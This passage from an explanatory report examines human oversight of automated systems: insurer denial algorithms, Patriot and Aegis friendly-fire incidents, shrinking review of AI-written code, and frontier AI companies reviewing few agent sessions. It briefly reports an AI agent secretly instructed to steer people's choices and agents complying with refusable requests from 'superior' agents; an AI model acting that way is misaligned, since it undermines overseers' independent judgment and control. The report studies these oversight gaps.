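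The case against Cigna is also unresolved. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims but let others continue because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 24 August, both sides asked for more time, and they had yet to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action.

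### Laws that require individual review

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but cannot end coverage because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

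California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar rules for state-regulated health insurers. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by calling its software simple code-matching. It may not apply to nH Predict, however, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and overrides many state rules.

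Neither set of rules limits how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour, or stops an insurer from judging staff by how closely they follow a prediction. UnitedHealth already says that a physician individually reviews every denial, so it could claim to comply without changing its targets. Many states already required a doctor's review when ProPublica reported on PxDx, and a former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the process.

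Individual review could still change the outcome if regulators checked how long each review took. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken doctors 20,000 hours instead of 100. Former executives said that a traditional denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. The nerve-test denials were expected to save only about $135 each, so Cigna would probably spend less by paying those claims than by reviewing them properly.

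## Patriot and Aegis air-defence crews

Regulators can make an insurer's doctors spend longer on each case, but an air-defence crew may have only a minute before a missile arrives. The US Army and Navy use automation that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them as hostile or not, and can fire at them. The Army's Patriot system has a radar, a control station and launchers on land, while the Navy's Aegis system is installed on warships. Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003, and an Aegis warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Both systems are much older than today's AI, but their crews also had to decide whether to rely on a machine's output.

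### Who decides to fire

Patriot and Aegis can both send an aircraft a coded signal called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares what the two systems can do by themselves. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can switch on.

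| Patriot | Aegis | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | The crew decides whether each object is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | The system labels each object |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | The system picks out threats, and the crew decides whether to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | The system fires unless someone stops it |

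The last two rows differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. The system holds fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires, so a crew that hesitates has in effect approved the shot.

Three people work in a Patriot control station: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. A tactical director at battalion headquarters coordinates several of these crews.

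John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains the origins of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and objects are harder to identify, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles. People are too slow to control every step of such an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army considered this a success and came to rely on the mode.

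### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

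The rules allowed the battery (a unit with its own radar and launchers) to defend itself, and the crew followed them. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found several other things that had gone wrong:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew didn't know.
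- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so the crew saw little of the wider air traffic.

The Army had fully trained these soldiers by its own standards. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had practised on generic threats, not false alarms. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The ministry's summary does not give the soldiers' ranks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the batteries and at battalion headquarters.

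Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot. The trade publication Breaking Defense says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the ministry says the crew launched the missile. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If that also happened with the Tornado, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown.

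The crew overrelied on Patriot, but the symbol, the flight path and the lack of an IFF reply all indicated a missile, and the crew could have died if they had waited. McCarthy notes in an MIT thesis on the accident that the board found no fault with them.

The number of friendly aircraft in the sky might have given the crew reason to doubt the symbol. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and only nine enemy ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. The two wrong shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but because real missiles were so rare, they made up 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The nine correct engagements were all against ballistic missiles, so the only time a crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was a Tornado. Judging how far to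 trust the symbol would also require knowing how often crews saw it and held their fire.

### A second look that failed

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado accident, commanders added a checkpoint before firing, without changing the software. They had batteries leave Patriot in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

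About a week after the F-16 incident, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their signals could create such "ghost tracks". According to Hawley, the tactical director ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare to fire, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Using its own radar to look for a missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

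The checkpoint failed because the action that prepared the system to fire also permitted it to fire. The director had not yet decided to accept the warning, so this was not overreliance in the usual sense. Anyone in a battery who remembered its mode had little time to ask whether the director remembered it too, and an order from a superior would have discouraged them from asking.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as the Army trained them to. Unlike the managers who cut bonuses for overrides, the board blamed an officer for not overriding a machine that the Army had taught its people to trust.

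The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. The rule could therefore have caused underreliance.

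### In charge only on paper

The US military requires "positive human control" over automated weapons. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term, and that in practice it can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

Operators can reject a wrong classification only if they know what else could produce the same symbol. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. After 1991, the Army also reduced crews' training and experience. It emphasised what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills", so crews could pass by performing a routine correctly without being able to recognise when it was wrong.

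Operators also had to know what was in the air around them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Staying alert was also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

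Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation was not just hindsight. One of the Army's investigators later told him he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley more modestly says that researchers like him can predict what kinds of errors will occur, but not when or how often. He also had a stake in the explanation, because the Army had ignored his advice.

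The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers, including trainers and evaluators, who ranked eight problems by how badly they could harm a mission. With 8 as the most harmful, not understanding how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged only 3.0. Most said their training had taught them not to simply accept the system's output.

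This does not show that automation bias has become rare, since people who trust a system too much may not realise it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system seemed more worried about automation bias than other soldiers, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The interviews also suggest that a lack of knowledge can cause automation bias, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt what the radar shows.

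### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that the Army and Navy used similar automation in very different ways. In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. This default, rote training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War biased crews towards trusting the system.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy favoured human judgment. Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify each object on an Aegis radar, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might malfunction and told them that their training would never end. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set standards for how well users must understand an automated system. Certification may not guarantee that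 understanding. Hawley says that Patriot training before the 2003 war focused too much on certifying crews and not enough on building their skills.

The evidence about the Army is stronger than the evidence about the Navy. The Navy manual dates from three years after the 1988 shootdown, so it doesn't show how the Navy had trained that crew. Under the manual, sailors who are short of time and can't get a correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following this instruction would also have treated the Tornado as hostile, because it sent no IFF reply. Having several people identify an object doesn't guarantee several careful checks either, as the experiments with second checkers found.

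### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. When Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on the radar, the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing. About four minutes after the plane appeared, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. The ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

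Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation, the reverse of the Patriot accidents. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, who cites the Navy's official investigation, reports only that Aegis supplied accurate data, including the altitude. The crew relied on Aegis too little if it identified the aircraft as civilian, but if it only displayed the data, they may have misread the altitude.

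The Navy and Congress attributed the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret what they see to fit the attack they expect. Ding describes two other explanations. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings. They may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

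Alternatively, Aegis may have given them the altitude of a different aircraft. It had labelled the airliner 4474, but may have automatically changed this to the number another American ship was using for it. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have got the Navy aircraft's. In that case, the crew's mistake was to trust the altitude Aegis gave them, and the accident would not be a case of bias against automation.

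Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Ding says whether anyone doubted the identification and told Captain Rogers. A sailor may have noticed the climb and kept quiet, as juniors sometimes do in front of senior colleagues. Someone may have spoken up without changing the captain's mind, or nobody may have noticed in time. Several crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, but if they had heard each other's reports or asked about the same wrong track number, their reports were not independent confirmation.

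### The case against the software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the Texas National Security Review that explanations based on training and culture miss earlier causes in how the systems were developed. Contractors built both systems by the waterfall method, in which they fix the requirements first, then design, write, test and deliver the software. Military users try it near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change much.

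Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems on ships during the Vietnam War, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. He recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

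Testing had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and its encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF system. Ding thinks better crews would not have made much difference, because they would still have had too little time and information to override Patriot.

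He contrasts these cases with flight-planning software that a US Air Force team, Kessel Run, developed with constant feedback from users. When the 2021 evacuation of Kabul overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This shows that engineers can adapt software quickly when they work closely with its users. The case is weaker evidence about weapons because it involved a single operation and planners had hours to solve the problem, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute.

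### Comparing the two explanations

Ding's claim that better crews would have made little difference is hard to reconcile with the Tornado accident. The crew could probably have avoided it by waiting, but the Army had trained them not to wait. Narrower software criteria would probably also have prevented it, even with the same crew. Since either change might have been enough, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The Army could also have responded to the test results by having the software corrected or by warning the crews, but it did neither.

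The F/A-18 accident gives more support to Ding's argument. Commanders changed the procedure but not the software, and the change failed because the system's automatic mode was all-or-nothing. A director who knew which mode the batteries were in could still have prevented the accident. The missing altitude indicator is a plausible cause of the Vincennes shootdown, but no one can test whether a better display would have changed what the crew did in those four minutes.

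The two explanations also overlap more than Ding suggests, because organisations buy and test the software. Hawley, whose research both sides cite, blames the Army's training as well as its procurement. The practical disagreement is whether to start with commanders, who can change training within months, or with procurement officials, whose decisions last for decades.

The evidence suggests that the Army's practices made it harder for Patriot crews to catch errors, but it does not show that the Navy's practices made Aegis safer. Kahn and colleagues accept that both approaches carry risks. Patriot shot down two aircraft by mistake and Aegis one. Even if both systems had faced equal risks for equally long, a 95% confidence interval for Patriot's accident rate would run from about a tenth of Aegis's rate to more than 100 times that rate. A comparison of deaths would favour Patriot, whose errors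 killed 3 people, while Aegis's killed 290.

The crews also faced different risks. The Patriot crews were defending troops on land, under skies full of coalition aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting at sea near a civilian air route, 15 years earlier and with different equipment. Comparing accidents also leaves out the times when a crew correctly held fire or correctly trusted the system. A fairer test would put Army and Navy crews through the same simulated attacks and false alarms, try each service's rules on each system, and count the friendly aircraft they shot down and the missiles they let through.

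## Reviewing AI-written code at software firms and AI developers

Programmers who check AI-written code usually have hours or days to do it, while a Patriot crew had about a minute to question a symbol on a display. If the programmers miss a bug, the company can often undo the change. But AI can write code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers may still have too little time for each change.

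Software teams used code review as a checkpoint long before AI wrote any of their code. Suppose one of the water company's programmers wants to change the software that sends out bills. She submits a "pull request", which shows colleagues the lines she would add and remove. A reviewer reads it, may comment on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for changes. After approval, she merges the change into the company's main code. If the change later causes trouble, someone can revert it, which restores the old lines.

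A programmer often asks an AI for a change and submits the result for review, so both she and the reviewer can catch any fault in it. Their checks are not independent, because the reviewer knows that the programmer was satisfied with the code. Each may also count on the other to read it carefully, as in the experiments on shared checking.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people check AI agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The records covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to fairly popular projects. Together, these reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

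Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. The share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (The rest included comments without a verdict as well as rejections.) About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. When Yu and colleagues instead grouped reviews by how many the person had already done, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This larger rise is less reliable if the last groups consist mostly of the busiest reviewers.

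The study measured reviewers' effort by counting the comments they attached to lines of code. The number of comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (rank correlation −0.556).

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually good, in which case approving more of it is justified.
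- Reviewers may have had too much work. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.
- Reviewers may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful reviews.

They favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. They argue that if trust were the whole explanation, reviewers would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

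But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone inspects code. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has nothing to write. Suppose reviewers never comment when they approve, and write 1.4 comments on average when they don't. They would average 1.01 comments per review at an approval rate of 27.9%, and 0.81 at 42.4%. That is nearly the whole fall, even though no reviewer has become less careful. Some real approvals come with comments, so this effect may explain less of the fall than the example suggests. It would also produce a negative correlation between approvals and comments.

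In January 2025, reviewers approved 38% of people's pull requests and 31% of agents' on the same projects, but by June they approved agents' about ten percentage points more often than people's. Reviewers therefore did not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter, so they probably did not become easier to review either. The change fits habituation to AI, but it also fits justified trust, because developers updated the agents during 2025.

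Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell justified trust from overreliance. They recommend that teams flag long runs of approvals by the same reviewer for a second inspection. If the second reviewers didn't know the first verdict, these inspections could provide evidence of the code's quality.

### A mandate to double output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Other companies have put more pressure on individuals. Coinbase, for example, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

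The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

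The company as a whole handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. An AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

These percentages don't show how the absolute numbers changed. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests, assuming that the shares and the volume cover the same months.

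| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

The target itself could have discouraged careful review. It counted the pull requests each engineer merged, so time spent reviewing a colleague's code did not raise the reviewer's own count, just as the invoice reviewer gained too little from a careful check to make it worth her time. But three times as much code would have strained reviewers even without a target. The mandate also applied to everyone from the same date, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes at the company around then.

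Rank may have become more important too. Adopting AI raised managers' output by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers below them, probably because managers who had written little code began to write more. Some reviewers may therefore have had to judge AI-written code submitted by their boss. The study by He and colleagues did not test whether reviewers approved such code more readily.

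Reviewers do not seem to have treated AI-written code more leniently than other code. Adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label after the mandate were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people. More comments could mean that reviewers read this code more closely, or that they found more wrong with it. At He and colleagues' company, the decline in human review seems to have affected all code, which fits overwork better than habituation to AI in particular.

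### What a flat revert rate shows

The company's reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, although one might expect them to rise if less human review let more faults through. He and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more, since a failed attempt takes little effort with AI.

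A flat revert rate can mean that review still works, but it can also mean that people find fewer of the faults. The share of merged changes that a company reverts because of faults is

f × d

where f is the share that are faulty and d is the chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change. If 4% of changes are faulty and the company reverts half of those, the rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and it reverts a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%. Out of 1,000 changes, the number of faulty ones left in place would have tripled, from 20 to 60.

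The value of d could have fallen. When fewer people have read the code, fewer are likely to recognise where a problem comes from. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a large change is harder to undo once other code depends on it, so developers may prefer to write a fix. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests as a whole (2.6 times against 1.8 times), but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

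It is also possible that code quality did not fall. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch, or the AI may have made fewer simple mistakes than the developers. Code review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, so some of the missing comments may have been explanations or questions that would not have prevented a fault. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository.

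AI-labelled pull requests were also about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, so developers seldom used AI to undo earlier changes, or seldom labelled it when they did. This does not show that developers undid AI-written changes less often, so it is little evidence about faults in those changes.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out hidden harm. That seems right, because many obvious faults would probably have shown up in the reverts. To look for less obvious faults, the company could ask experienced reviewers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes, without telling them who had approved each one. It could also trace each serious failure back to the change that caused it.

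### People's role inside AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI also use it to write their own code, including code for developing new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have published about this practice. The report is from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that wants governments to require more disclosure.

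Anthropic said in November 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it merges. OpenAI reported that AI agents in its research organisation did 5.7 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures how carefully people check the AI's work.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people review only a tiny share of agents' sessions for safety. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions go to a person for safety review. Anthropic says its staff read about 50 sessions a week, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is 0.0001% of the total or less. These percentages don't measure how much code people read before merging it, since a programmer may read all the code from a session that no safety reviewer sees.

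Public code gives a limited view of review before merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other code, but this rate can fall just because changes get longer, even if reviewers write as many comments on each change. AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

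In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic acknowledges that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The quoted statement does not specify how often this happens, or whether staff do it because they trust Claude, are in a hurry, or have managers who expect it. An engineer can also have good reason to accept code she only partly understands, for example if it passes thorough tests and is easy to undo.

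People still decide whether to release a model. The companies' policies leave the most important decisions to senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Anthropic says it is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as AI does more of its research, but has not said which ones.

People with formal authority over a decision may not judge it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which an AI agent was secretly instructed to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agent's influence requires comparing this figure with how often people would have chosen the same option without it. AI agents also help to summarise and analyse the results of safety tests. An executive who reads only such a summary is in a similar position to the water company's investment committee,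 which saw only the final figure.

### The cost of waiting for people

Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to hand over these remaining decisions too. A research project can go no faster than its slowest stage allows, so as AI speeds up the other stages, human review takes up more of the total time. If people's work originally takes a share h of the time and AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

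1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of them for human review. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and review takes 71% of the time instead of 20%. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't speed up more than fivefold unless the company also shortens the review. Halving the review would now cut the project's total time by 36%, compared with 10% before AI.

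According to Pistillo and colleagues, the disadvantage of reviewing code is greatest when companies believe that an early lead could become permanent, because the best AI will help build its successor. A company may then cut its reviews because it expects its rivals to do so, even if they would all prefer to keep reviewing.

The report also cites an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing the wait would make a single session five times as fast, but the company would gain much less if its engineers run many sessions at once and leave some open overnight.

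Higher costs alone do not justify dropping a check, because a faulty release may also do more harm as AI becomes more capable. But people outside the company may suffer much of that harm, so the company, like the invoice reviewer, may have too little reason to make checks the public would want.

### The case for selective review

Having people review only a small share of code can still be a good use of their time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that large organisations had too few reviewers even before AI began writing code, and recommends assigning reviewers where they can change the outcome.

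Suppose a company has 1,000 changes to review and 100 hours to do it, and 50 of the changes contain a serious fault. If reviewers spend six minutes on each change and catch 20% of the faults, they find 10. If they instead spend an hour on each of the 100 changes they consider riskiest, they might catch 80% of the faults in those. They would then find 20 faults if those 100 changes contain half of the total, but only 4 if the selection is no better than random. Selective review finds more faults than reviewing everything if the selected changes contain more than a quarter of the total.

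The company also has to find out whether it is choosing the right changes to review. If nobody examines the other 900, reviewers may believe these are safe when they contain 25 faults or more. Examining a few at random would help. Developers might also learn which changes escape review and split up their work so that less of it is reviewed.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go without human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads. Otherwise, tired reviewers may skip whatever arrives last. Reviewers at the company they studied may already have been somewhat selective, since the average number of human comments per pull request seems to have risen after the mandate, even though a smaller share of pull requests got any. If reviewers looked most closely at the riskiest changes, the fall from 39% to 21% may have done little harm, but it is not clear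 whether they did.

The same reasoning could support Anthropic's 50 sessions a week, if those are where a person's judgment matters most. Selection is less useful for model release decisions, which are few and can each have serious consequences.

### Senior and junior AI agents

At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed more pull requests than people did. When AI agents check each other's work, developers often make one of them a manager. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents defer to those of higher rank, as people do.

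Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rate how positive film reviews were. He introduced one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", showed each the other's rating, and let both revise their own. The junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59% of trials, while the senior moved towards the junior's in 24%.

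Barkett's labels combined rank with expertise, so the junior model may have treated the senior's rating as better evidence. Ability mattered more than the labels. When he paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model deferred in roughly three-quarters of trials whichever label it had. The stronger model deferred in 37% of trials as the senior and about 75% as the junior.

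Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, found smaller effects. They gave six models roles such as principal and teacher, or manager and employee, and had one agent try to persuade the other. GPT-5 succeeded in 18.2% of conversations as the superior and 15.7% as the subordinate. Across the six models, superiors succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than subordinates, and the gaps were smaller for larger models.

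In a second test, one agent asked the other for something it should refuse, such as a dirty joke. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from superiors and 5.2% from subordinates. In both tests, another copy of GPT-5 judged the outcome. Human raters agreed with its judgments in about 80% of the cases they checked, so its errors could hide differences this small. The errors could also create such differences if the judge is biased toward finding that superiors got their way.

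None of these experiments measured how often a junior agent accepted a superior's wrong answer. Changing one's mind is a mistake only if the first view was better, and many of the topics, such as how positive a film review is, have no single right answer.

### Flat and hierarchical teams of agents

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested whether giving an AI manager authority improves a team's work. Teams of five AI agents wrote reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each laptop got one report from a hierarchical team, whose manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and one from a flat team, whose manager could only comment. For each laptop, the two teams had the same roles, tools and models. A panel of five AI models scored the 86 reports from 1 to 5.

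The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62, p = .009) and clarity (a difference of about 0.09, p = .030). The hierarchical teams used about 50% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than the flat teams.

The difference seems to have come from the revisions. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were much like the flat teams' reports. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer typically kept about 88% of the draft and added qualifications such as "may" and "could". The final hierarchical reports had 53% more of these words per thousand. In the 11 cases where the manager asked for no revision, the hierarchical report scored slightly higher than the flat one, but with so few cases this could be chance.

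Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. The experiment supports only the claim about harm, because nearly every report from both kinds of team gave the laptops' specifications correctly, leaving almost no factual errors for a manager to find. The evidence that quality fell is also weak, because the judges were the same five models that had written the reports. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the flat team's in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. Some of the added qualifications may have been justified, since a handful of customer reviews is limited evidence about a laptop.

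These experiments do not show how people behave under a manager. The junior models could not lose pay, a promotion or a colleague's goodwill, and Agachan and colleagues note that an agent faced no penalty for ignoring its manager. The models may have deferred because their developers had trained them to follow instructions, or because they imitate how people write about bosses and subordinates. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini favours the second explanation, saying the models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation".

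Hundreds of runs of one model also measure only that model's behavior, so they don't capture how much people differ from each other, and another model may give a different result. Barkett says the pattern he found differs from human hierarchies, where status can outweigh signs of competence. Agachan and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI manager improved the performance of a team of people. That manager coordinated the work only by communicating and had no power to send it back, so the two results could differ for that reason or because the workers were human.
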